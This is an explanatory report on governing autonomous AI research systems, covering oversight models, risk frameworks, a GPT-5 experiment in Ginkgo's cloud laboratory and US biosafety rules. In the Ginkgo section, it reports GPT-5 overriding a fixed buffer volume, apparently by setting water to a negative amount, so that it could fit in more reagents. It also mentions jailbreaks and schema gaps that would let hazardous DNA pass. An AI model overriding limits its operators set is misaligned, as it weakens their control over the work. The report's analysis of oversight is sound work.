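# Governance of AI scientists: international rules and human oversight of autonomous research

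## What AI scientists are and who oversees them

An AI scientist is a system that forms hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, interprets the results and revises its ideas, with a stated degree of autonomy. Some work entirely in software, for instance by rewriting machine-learning code and measuring whether it improves. Others send commands to robots that handle chemicals or living cells. The rules of research were developed for human scientists. A named scientist proposes an experiment, a committee or safety officer reviews it, and journal referees assess the results. Governance of AI scientists concerns what happens to those checks when software takes over the steps between them.

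### Four classes of system

People use the name loosely. The computer scientist Ross King, whose group built the first robot scientists, offers the clearest set of distinctions. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, separates four classes:

- A scientific assistant supports particular tasks, such as searching the literature or analysing data, under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and runs a whole chain of computational work, from the idea through the code to the written report, but need not touch anything physical.
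- A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. It works in a closed loop, meaning that the results of one round determine the next without a person redesigning it.
- An AI scientist joins these abilities together and also holds explicit hypotheses, which it revises as evidence comes in.

A self-driving laboratory can find the temperature that gives the best yield from a reaction without explaining why that temperature works. King expects an AI scientist to propose explanations and choose the experiment that distinguishes between them. A cloud laboratory, an automated facility that customers operate remotely through software, fits none of the four classes by itself. The review *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* distinguishes a cloud laboratory, which carries out instructions, from a robot scientist, which also forms the hypotheses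 and designs the experiments. An AI scientist can, however, use a cloud laboratory as a customer.

Other researchers classify these systems differently. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, treat "robot scientist", "AI scientist" and "self-driving lab" as names for much the same thing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, count Robin, a language-model system that proposed a new use for an existing drug, as an example of full autonomy. King classes Robin as an agentic system because its physical work is not fully automated.

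The numbered scales of autonomy also conflict. On King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 3 system runs closed loops within a question and a set of actions that people have fixed in advance. For Wei and colleagues, a level 3 system conducts the entire cycle of discovery independently. A regulation that simply said "level 3" would therefore cover quite different systems depending on which scale was used. King advises assigning the level from a record of what people actually did during the work and weighting their interventions by importance, since supplying the decisive idea matters more than replacing a bottle of reagent.

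Work on AI scientists began well before language models. DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s, inferred chemical structures from measurements that people gave it. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam, which King and his colleagues commissioned at the end of 2005, gathered its own data by generating hypotheses about yeast genes and testing them with laboratory robots. Its successor, Eve, screened drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) reported that Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day and had helped to show that TNP-470, a compound once investigated against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite. That finding came from Eve's conventional mode, which works through a library of compounds and retests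 the hits, rather than from its learning cycles. From 2023 onwards, developers used large language models to direct the work. Coscientist and ChemCrow planned chemistry and operated laboratory equipment, The AI Scientist went from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, and Co-Scientist and Robin generated biomedical hypotheses. Adam could run one family of yeast experiments, whereas the newer systems take requests in plain English and move between tools, which makes it much harder for a supervisor to list in advance what they might do.

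### One research cycle and its checks

Adam's main study is a good place to see what supervisors traditionally checked, because Sparkes and colleagues documented every stage.

The cycle starts with a question, which Adam's makers chose. They asked which yeast genes carry the instructions for certain enzymes that biologists know exist in yeast but have never traced to a gene. At this point a senior scientist and usually a funder would ask whether the work is worth doing and whether anyone should do it at all.

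The next step is to form hypotheses. Adam's software did this by looking up genes that produce the same enzymes in other organisms, searching for similar sequences in yeast and treating each match as a candidate. It produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. A supervisor would ask whether each hypothesis was new and consistent with existing knowledge in the field, and whether testing it could be dangerous.

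The software designed experiments that compared yeast strains lacking the candidate gene with normal yeast, each grown with and without a particular nutrient, in several replicates. Supervisors check the design for proper controls and enough repeats. Most formal approval also happens at this stage. A biosafety committee considers the organisms and the containment, and an ethics committee considers any human participants or animals. A closed-loop system makes approval harder because it redesigns the experiment after every round, so the committee has to approve a range of possible experiments instead of just one.

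Automation then extended to running the experiments. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days, and needed people only to bring supplies and remove waste. In an ordinary laboratory, the person at the bench often notices problems such as a cracked tube or a wrong label, and the supervisor reads the notebook afterwards. A robot's log can be far more detailed than a notebook and still be misleading. King gives the example of a machine that is instructed to dispense 100 microlitres but dispenses a different amount because of a blockage or drifting calibration. The log needs to record both the instructed amount and the amount actually dispensed.

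During analysis, a supervisor goes back to the raw data and looks for another explanation. Adam's software confirmed 12 of its 20 hypotheses, but Sparkes and colleagues judged one of those conclusions incorrect. Adam had predicted that a gene called YIL033C produces a glutaminase, and tests with 11 nutrients supported the prediction. But the gene is also involved in a control system that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of yeast included no such systems. The gene may do both jobs. Someone who audited only Adam's records would have found a sound experiment that supported the hypothesis, because catching the problem required knowledge from outside the model.

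The last stage is publication, when authors vouch for the work and referees examine it. Adam's makers repeated three of the 12 confirmed results by hand and found support for six more in the existing literature. That left three resting on the robot's data alone, even though the team was careful, had good reason to check, and had only 12 results to cover.

### Sources of harm and a proposed framework

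A wrong entry in a yeast database does little damage, but AI scientists could cause more serious harm. *Risks of AI scientists*, a 2025 perspective article in *Nature Communications* by Tang, Jin and colleagues, classifies the risks by the user's intent, the scientific domain and what could be harmed.

Risks from AI scientists can be grouped by user intent, domain, and what is harmed. A malicious user may ask outright for something dangerous, or may split the job into innocuous parts that become harmful only in combination. A well-meaning user may still cause a hazard if the system picks a synthesis that gives off toxic gas. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological, physical (such as a robot arm striking someone), informational (leaked patient data or false conclusions), and emerging technologies. The harm can be to the natural environment, to human health, or to society and the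 economy through lost jobs and unequal access to science. One incident can belong to several of these categories.

Operational safety means preventing accidents and execution errors in the laboratory, while biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biological materials, methods or knowledge. Intent makes the largest practical difference because few safeguards work against both accidents and misuse. For example, a gas sensor can help prevent an accident, but it can't stop a customer who lies about what an order is for.

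Tang and colleagues also describe how the parts of a typical system can fail. The language model may state falsehoods or comply with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training. The planning component may overlook long-term consequences or keep retrying a step that cannot work. The part that carries out the plan may choose the wrong instrument or send a bad command, and the system's stored knowledge may not include the fact that a compound is toxic. A sequence of steps can be dangerous even when each step looks right on its own, so the researchers want evaluators to judge what a system does in context as well as what it writes.

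Tang and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts: human regulation, agent alignment and environmental feedback. Under human regulation, developers would need certification, and users would need to earn a licence through training and a test, as drivers do. Specialist committees would assess the risks of autonomous research, much as review boards assess clinical studies, and outside reviewers would see details only after critical incidents. Agent alignment would shape the system's own dispositions by training it on step-by-step records of how experts work, though Tang and colleagues admit that such records are scarce because papers seldom describe the order in which researchers did things. Environmental feedback concerns the system's contact with the world. Developers would restrict its tools, let it practise in simulation, and require it to get approval from a committee of experts before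 using the most critical tools. A new system would start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gain freedom as it met safety targets.

The framework is a proposal, and its case for licensing rests on a comparison with cars and clinical trials rather than on any test of licensing itself. Tang and colleagues concede that more thorough checks slow a system down and that enforcement across borders is hard. Another weakness is that licensing reaches only the people who apply for a licence. Someone with a freely downloadable model and bad intentions will not apply, and the useful barriers against that person are controls on materials and equipment.

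### In the loop, on the loop, and at the gate

Most proposals for overseeing AI scientists focus on how closely a person controls the system. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system and can intervene but does not approve each action. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends choosing between such arrangements based on the system's purpose and risk.

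An approval gate is a fixed point where the system must stop until a person authorises the next step. A laboratory might let an AI scientist design enzymes on a computer overnight but require approval before it orders any DNA, and again before a robot opens a hazardous reagent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends "significant checkpoints" of this kind for high-stakes or irreversible actions by AI agents, along with regular audits of whether the human oversight still works.

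Gates appeal because approving every step is impractical. A supervisor who approved each of Adam's 1,000 daily experiments would have had less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. This volume is one reason oversight has become a research subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists oversight among ten principles for managing agents. Wei and colleagues expect laboratories to become "human-on-the-loop" hubs where a few people coordinate many agents. King would vary the level of oversight with the system's demonstrated performance, the uncertainty, the possible harm and whether that harm could be undone.

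Requiring a person to oversee an AI system does not guarantee that anything gets checked. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples of how oversight fails. It defines oversight as "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and as "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. One common failure is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because a machine gave it. In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy dropped significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. Another failure is lack of authority. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external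 advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. These cases come from hospitals and schools, but a biosafety officer who can read a robot's log without being able to halt its run has the same lack of authority.

King judges a human approver by whether that person has the information, time, authority and competence to intervene. He also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This shortfall was most common in decision-making tasks. The result is a good argument against having people second-guess routine choices that a system already makes well. It is a weaker argument against approval gates, because a gate on work with a dangerous pathogen exists to stop one rare event, and average accuracy is weak evidence of whether people would stop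 it.

### Four bodies of rules

Suppose a university team asks an AI scientist to improve an enzyme. The system designs variants, orders the DNA, has a robot insert it into bacteria and tests the product on patients' blood samples. The team then writes a paper. Four sets of rules may apply, and each covers something different.

**AI law** applies to the system and to the organisations that build or use it. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) note in their report on a seminar about oversight that Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI. An AI scientist may or may not count as high-risk. It may also not be covered at all, because some AI laws contain a research exemption, which excludes systems built or used for research.

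**Laboratory safety and biosecurity law** applies to materials, premises and workers. It governs containment of the modified bacteria, permits for dangerous organisms and disposal of waste. These duties still apply when software chooses the experiment, though the people who drafted them generally had a human experimenter in mind. Synthesis screening also belongs in this category, whether a country makes it compulsory or leaves it to suppliers. It means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material is made.

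**Research ethics and integrity rules** cover the people whom the research affects and the conduct of the researchers. An ethics committee would review the use of the patients' blood. Integrity rules forbid fabrication and call for honest records. King worries in particular about "the industrialisation of error", in which one faulty model or dataset spreads the same hidden mistake through thousands of results. He wants laboratories to keep the model's version, the important prompts, the execution logs and the rejected alternatives. Together these would form an audit trail, which is a record of what a system did, on whose authority and with what result, complete enough for someone else to check.

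**Funders and publishers** can set conditions on grants and manuscripts. A funder can require a safety plan before it pays. Journals generally refuse to list an AI system as an author because software cannot take responsibility for a paper; King would keep human guarantors but record the machine's contribution in detail. Funders and publishers can change these conditions quickly, and researchers have a strong reason to comply because they need money and publications. A company that pays for its own experiments and publishes nothing is not subject to them.

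King argues that regulators should treat the models, instruments, people and organisations as one system, because a model that seems safe by itself can become dangerous once it has access to purchasing and laboratory equipment. With four separate sets of rules, everyone involved can reasonably assume that someone else is looking at the dangerous part. He proposes that each institution draw up a responsibility map before it switches anything on, naming who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend it, who verifies the conclusions, who investigates and reports failures, and who is legally accountable.

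Such a map is harder to draw across borders than inside one university, because the model may run in one country, the cloud laboratory may be in another and the customer may live in a third. Harmonisation means making different jurisdictions' rules the same or compatible. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one jurisdiction accepts checks made under another's rules. For example, a DNA order screened in one country would not need screening again in another. King lists synthesis screening among the matters that call for international coordination.

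## GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on six months of experiments designed by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and carried out by robots in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. The chemistry was harmless and the companies published a lot of detail, so the case is a good example of what people still check when a model designs thousands of experiments. The main account is a preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

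The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a technique that produces proteins without growing living cells. Technicians break cells open, collect the protein-making machinery in a liquid called the lysate, and mix it with DNA for the desired protein, energy sources, salts and chemical building blocks.

The team tested its recipes on a single protein, superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP). Because sfGFP glows, an instrument that measures light can measure how much of it a reaction has made. This let the whole project focus on lowering the cost per gram.

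### From a design to a measurement

GPT-5 designed its experiments for plates, which are plastic trays with 384 small wells that each hold one 20-microlitre reaction. A full plate tested 78 recipes, or compositions, in four wells each, and the remaining wells held controls and purified sfGFP for calibration. For each plate, GPT-5 produced a structured data file that listed what should go in each well.

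Software then checked the file against a schema, a formal description of a valid plate. Ginkgo's staff had written the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed.

The team chose among the valid designs in three ways. In the first three rounds, a second language model, instructed to act as a principal investigator, criticised and scored them. In the next two rounds, the team used no scores. In the last round, it graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the second model's scores identified better designs, since the best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. That result is relevant to anyone who hopes to have one model review another's experiments, although the reviewer here was judging scientific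 promise and not safety.

Custom code turned each chosen plate into a run on Catalyst, the software that controls Ginkgo's robots. Ginkgo's staff had written all the protocols, so GPT-5 could decide what went into a well but not how the machines behaved. Each robot is a cart with one instrument and an arm, and a track runs between the carts. The robots dispensed the ingredients, kept the plate at 30°C, usually for 20 hours, and measured the fluorescence.

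The code then sent the protein yields back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and proposed more plates. This took the model about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. In the first three rounds, GPT-5 had little information besides the yields. When the laboratory was busy, some plates incubated for up to 30 hours instead of 20, but GPT-5 received the actual incubation times only from the fourth round onwards. Without these times, it could have attributed an effect of the longer incubation to the recipe.

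### The results and who earned them

The best recipe made sfGFP for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Michael Jewett's laboratory held the previous record, and the doctoral student Meagan Olsen had tested 1,231 combinations there in four months, according to Nature's *Will self-driving 'robot labs' replace biologists?* Smith and colleagues took the old figures from Olsen's published results.

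The gain may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve others, only six showed up on a standard gel, though a more sensitive test detected nine. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, was unsurprised and told Brian Buntz, "You get what you optimize for" (*Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs*, 2026).

It is also hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. A litre of Olsen's mix cost $1,676, while a litre of the winning mix cost about $1,283, based on the preprint's figures. Only about $65 of that $393 difference comes from the reagents, which were the part GPT-5 was adjusting. The rest comes from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard protocol fixed both amounts for every well. GPT-5's recipes probably reduced the cost more by raising the yield than by making the reagents cheaper, but Ginkgo's staff also contributed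 to the higher yield by improving the lysate and the DNA partway through.

In Buntz's other article on the project, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026), Jewett called the result "broadly similar" to his own recipe and said it was difficult to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped. There is also good evidence that GPT-5 contributed ideas of its own. Before it had seen Olsen's preprint, it suggested replacing an expensive group of nucleotides with cheaper precursors, the same swap that was central to Jewett's savings.

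### What people did in each round

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention consisted largely of preparing, loading and unloading supplies. That is a fair description of the hours when the robots were running, but the paper's account of the six rounds shows that people did much more over the six months.

| Round | Plates | Compositions | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated stock solutions and tested them by hand, because identical reactions were giving different yields |
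| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Had GPT-5 rank the extra reagents it had suggested, then bought the ones that were on sale |
| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Made new reagents available; after the round, changed the DNA template and improved the lysate |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, data-analysis software, Olsen's preprint and much fuller data; retested the best recipes in other containers |
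| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No new change reported |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced the experts' rubric for scoring GPT-5's reasoning |

The change to the stock solutions shows how the model and the staff cooperated. In its early notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the spread between replicates, which exceeded 40% on some plates. Finding and fixing the cause took people who could handle the liquids. Staff diluted several stocks so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, switched to a different form of one ingredient and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline to stop it from precipitating. The typical spread fell to 17%.

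People also did work that the table doesn't cover. Before the first plate, they chose the problem, the objective and the limits on GPT-5's designs. They wrote the schema, the connecting code and the robots' protocols. During the runs, they made lysate and protein standards, monitored the laboratory remotely and corrected the schema after a faulty plate. They also ran the tests in 2-millilitre tubes by hand, which produced the headline figures of $422 and 3.04 grams per litre. In the 384-well plates that the robots used, the same recipe yielded 0.29 grams per litre, because small wells let in less oxygen.

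The largest improvement came in Step 3, which introduced the new tools, the fuller data, Olsen's preprint, the new DNA template and the better lysate at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* correctly concluded that the process was not purely autonomous and that nobody could attribute the gains precisely. If an autonomy rating should depend on what people did, weighted by importance, as King proposes, Step 3 should lower this project's rating considerably.

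The preprint's totals are inconsistent. The plates in the table add up to 480, which matches the total in the results, but the compositions add up to 28,008 rather than the reported 29,527. Later, the preprint gives totals of "over 580" plates and 36,000 compositions. OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), also gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 compositions. Smith and colleagues explain neither discrepancy. Both pairs of totals work out at about 62 compositions per plate, so the larger pair probably includes about a hundred additional plates, not just a looser count of compositions. Those plates could have been trial runs, repeats or runs whose data never went back to GPT-5, but that is a guess. An inspector could not tell from the published record how many experiments the system ran, although the machines presumably logged every one.

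### What the schema checked

The schema had three layers. For each ingredient, it checked that the laboratory had the reagent in stock and that the volume was within the permitted range. It also checked the number of replicates for each composition, and the dimensions, layout and controls of the whole plate. An example on Ginkgo's public code page, *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, lists 17 ingredients whose volumes total exactly 11 microlitres, the volume left in a 20-microlitre reaction after the fixed amounts of buffer, DNA and lysate.

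These checks kept GPT-5 from proposing experiments that the robots could not perform. They were worse at screening out experiments that made no sense. One plate passed the checks even though GPT-5's code had converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly and added only glucose and ribose to each well. The reactions lacked the building blocks they needed and produced no protein. Any biochemist who looked at the design would have seen the mistake.

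In another plate, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, and the reactions came out larger than 20 microlitres. The team then tightened the schema. Scientific American reports what seems to be the same incident, citing Joy Jiao of OpenAI, but says the model had set the amount of water to a negative number. In that account, Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume, whereas Smith and colleagues say they discovered both flaws after the runs. If the technicians did notice beforehand, a person caught a design that broke the rules and the experiment still went ahead. This did no harm with a green protein, but if the material had been hazardous, someone should have had to authorise the exception and record the reason.

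The schema doesn't address whether an experiment should happen. It has no field for the purpose of a plate, the hazard of the product or the identity of the person asking. The example file also leaves out the DNA template, because the robots added the same DNA to every reaction. If someone had loaded DNA for a toxin instead of sfGFP, the design file would have looked identical and the schema would have accepted it. People kept this project safe by choosing in advance a harmless protein, a closed list of reagents and protocols that GPT-5 could not rewrite. Screening of customers and DNA sequences, and compliance with American biosafety rules, would have to happen outside the schema.

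*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) uses the term "syntax-to-safety gap" for the difference between instructions that a machine can execute and instructions that are safe to execute. The paper proposes a system that simulates each run first and rejects robot movements that would cause a collision and reagents that would react dangerously. Such a simulator would improve operational safety but do little for biosecurity, since a run without accidents can still produce a dangerous protein.

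OpenAI acknowledged that the results "may have implications for biosecurity" and said it assesses and mitigates them through its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The Decoder pointed out that the companies named no concrete measures beyond that.

### The arithmetic of review

Smith and colleagues report no point at which a person had to approve a plate before it ran. People were on the loop, and they made many changes between rounds. How much work would it have been to require a person's approval before each plate ran?

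Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to read each composition's list of ingredients and notice an odd quantity. Reviewing all 29,527 compositions would take about 984 hours, or nearly 25 working weeks of 40 hours. The project lasted about 26 weeks, so one person who did nothing else could just about have kept up, which makes review more feasible than the number of experiments suggests.

The delay from review would have been harder to accept than the labour. One reviewer would have needed 260 hours, or six and a half weeks, to read the 7,809 compositions in Step 5 alone, while the team completed Steps 3 to 5 together in two months. More reviewers would shorten the wait, but the work is dull, and people who have approved several thousand harmless recipes are unlikely to read the next one carefully.

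If the reviewer instead spends ten minutes on each whole plate, the 480 plates take 80 hours, or two working weeks spread over half a year, and Step 5 takes about 21 hours. Using the larger totals from the announcement changes little, raising the figures to 1,200 hours for compositions and 97 hours for plates.

| Unit of review | Time per unit | Number of units | Total time | Time for Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
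| Composition | 2 minutes | 29,527 | 984 hours | 260 hours |
| Plate | 10 minutes | 480 | 80 hours | 21 hours |

Reviewing by plate saves time because the reviewer doesn't read most of the recipes. Ten minutes for about 62 compositions is less than ten seconds each, so in practice the reviewer would check the plate's layout, its controls, the range of each ingredient and perhaps GPT-5's stated reasons. That is enough to catch faults that affect every well. Both of the flawed plates that the team reported had such faults, so a plate reviewer might well have stopped them.

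A plate reviewer would probably miss a single strange recipe. Each composition takes up four of the 384 wells, about 1% of the plate, and is lost in any summary unless software first flags unusual wells. In this project, a strange recipe would have wasted a few drops of reagent. If each composition contained a different DNA sequence, however, the strange one could be the only thing on the plate worth reviewing. Ten minutes per plate is therefore reasonable when the worst possible well is harmless, and somebody has to establish that before choosing the plate as the unit of review. Neither kind of review would catch a danger that builds up over several ordinary-looking plates.

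*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) also describes a laboratory agent that needs human approval, but only once per campaign. A person approves the objective, the method, the candidate wells, the injection volume and the budget, and the agent then works alone within those limits. It cannot use an unapproved well, exceed the budget or alter its own record of actions, and a person can halt it with an emergency stop. This focuses human attention on the limits, where it matters most, but it relies on software to enforce the limits and on the approver to foresee what the agent might do within them.

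Ginkgo's project had something close to such a gate by accident. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new reagents, but it could use each one only after a person had bought it and added it to the list. Assessing the hazards of each for an hour would have taken about three working days in total, far less than reading either the recipes or the plates. The staff instead chose reagents by commercial availability, which ruled out most of the enzymes GPT-5 had proposed.

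### How much supervision is enough

The companies' argument for light supervision starts with how slow ordinary laboratory work is. In *What is an autonomous lab?*, Ginkgo Bioworks says that progress is limited mainly by the manual work of producing good data, more than by ideas or analysis. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares its laboratory to Waymo's driverless taxis, in which the passenger picks the destination and the computer drives, so having a person approve every turn would defeat the purpose. Shetty adds that automation improves the human part of the work. She told NPR for *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) that she used to rush her designs to leave time for pipetting, and now spends longer on them while the robots work overnight.

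The low error rate that the companies can also cite, two flawed plates out of 480, counts only the flaws that people found after a run. It excludes designs that the schema rejected, and it would miss subtle mistakes, because a recipe with one wrong quantity looks just like one that works poorly. The companies' cost argument is also weak. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, not staff, dominate the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. If so, 80 hours of a biochemist's time is a minor expense. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. They funded the work, all the authors are current or former employees, and Ginkgo sells the carts, the laboratory time and the improved reaction mix.

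Critics reply that speed does not guarantee reliability and that people still have to verify and interpret what the machines produce, a concern throughout Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Others doubt that such systems will be useful in experiments with no clear measure of progress, according to Nature's *Daily briefing*. This objection also matters for safety. The glucose-and-ribose bug was noticeable because nothing on the plate glowed, but in an experiment without such an obvious signal, it could have gone into the results unnoticed. Experts whom NTI consulted for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* added that cloud laboratories remain largely "monomodular", meaning they automate particular workflows and lack flexibility. For now, that limits what an unsupervised model can do with one.

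Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, worries more about who will give the instructions. He told NPR that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from researchers in the field, similarly warns about capable models with remote access to laboratories, a problem it says current biosecurity policy does not address.

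The February experiment can't show how serious that risk is, because its conditions were so favourable. The preprint has more than 40 authors from Ginkgo alone, and they had picked the protein, stocked the reagents and written the protocols. On March 2, 2026, Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers, with prices from $39 per run. The company told Pharmaceutical Technology that it wants the service to work equally well whether a person or an AI model requests the protocol. Ginkgo's staff knew what all of GPT-5's plates were for because they had set the goal, but they have to find out the purpose of an order from an outside researcher or that researcher's model.

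## The Genesis Mission and United States rules

The United States government is assembling a national system, similar to Ginkgo's private cloud laboratory, in which AI agents would plan research and direct experiments across federal laboratories. President Donald Trump launched this project, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on November 24, 2025. He assigned it to the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories and their supercomputers.

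### The platform and its deadlines

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the department to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform is meant to combine supercomputers, federal datasets, simulation tools and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data, in this case scientific data). It will also include AI agents that "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows", along with equipment for autonomous experiments and manufacturing. The White House press release *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the platform as "closed-loop". Under King's classification, agents and robots connected in this way would be at least a self-driving laboratory. The order also calls for agents that test new hypotheses, which would bring the platform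 closer to an AI scientist.

The order sets its deadlines in days from signing, which gives these dates:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges, in fields that include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely |
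| July 22, 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments, and the standards they need |
| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | Send the President the first annual report |

The July review matters most for oversight because it covers "technical and operational standards". These could determine whether an agent may start a run on its own or must wait for approval, which the order doesn't specify.

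It is much more specific about security. The platform must meet federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must follow uniform, strict procedures for access to data, models and computers, and comply with privacy and export-control law. The department must also set "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for anyone who wants to use the platform.

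These controls on who gets access should help with biosecurity, since a vetted user is less likely to be planning harm, and they address part of Drew Endy's concern about who will be giving the instructions. They do much less for operational safety, because an honest user's agent can still cause an accident. Vetting also assumes that the user is a person. If an agent submits the jobs, the department can check only the background of the person who started it, and that person may not know what the agent ordered.

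The order has no provision on biosafety or on human approval of experiments. The topics it lists for the annual report include scientific results, partnerships and student participation, but not accidents or near misses. Other rules cover some of these gaps. For example, the department's worker safety regulation requires the contractors that run its laboratories to have a biosafety committee or an equivalent if they work with biological agents. But that regulation was not written with experiments run by software in mind.

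### The first year

According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), published on the Mission's first anniversary, the Mission had started 297 research projects at 369 institutions and secured $2.5 billion worth of AI tools and computing from its partners. It had also switched on its first supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The list of national challenges had grown from 26 to 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part. A $293 million call for proposals in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

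The last awards of the year came in October. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put the new Phase II awards at $159 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts twelve of these and six smaller Phase I projects. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.)

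Those figures mostly measure inputs, not how many experiments AI agents already direct. Two of the projects the department highlights largely involve computation and planning, unlike experiments in which a robot handles live cultures, though a mistake in either could be expensive. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours. Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, will apply AI to the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants.

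Critics have accused the government of paying for the Genesis Mission by taking money from other research. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science and head of the Mission, disputed such reports in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The dispute also matters for governance, because the main safety rules in American biology are conditions of federal grants.

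### Biosafety rules follow the money

No general federal statute requires a biologist, human or artificial, to get permission before starting an experiment. Several narrower rules apply, each under different conditions.

The oldest is a set of guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, on work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all its work of this kind, including projects with other funders. It must also have a biosafety committee, and the lead scientist may not start or modify an experiment that needs the committee's approval before getting it.

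The word "modify" means that a closed-loop system needs new approval whenever its next design falls outside what the committee agreed to. The laboratory would therefore need software that stops the system at the edge of the approved range. The guidelines put the duty on the lead scientist, so an AI scientist's departure from the protocol is that person's violation, even if it happens while no one is supervising the system.

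Dual-use research is work that could do good but could also readily be turned to harm. A federal policy issued in 2024 covers two kinds: certain experiments with listed dangerous agents and toxins, and experiments that could create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Scientists must flag such work, their institutions must review it and the funding agency must agree to a plan for managing the risk. The policy binds federally funded research and encourages others to follow it. It encourages but does not require oversight of purely computational work, which would include the work of an AI scientist that designs sequences but controls no robots.

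Trump ordered a replacement on May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy took effect. That order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, made several changes:

- It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, until a new policy was ready.
- It ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries that the administration considers a concern or poorly supervised.
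- It called for new grant terms under which a violation could cost an institution up to five years of federal life-science funding.
- It told the White House science office to write the new policy within 120 days, and within 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal money.

The 120 days ran out in early September 2025, and no new policy had appeared when Trump launched the Genesis Mission that November. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argued that the timing gave the government an opportunity to update its dual-use oversight to fit the Mission, now that AI, large datasets and automated laboratories are speeding up research. This makes sense, since the Mission covers biotechnology and the same White House office has a leading part in both efforts.

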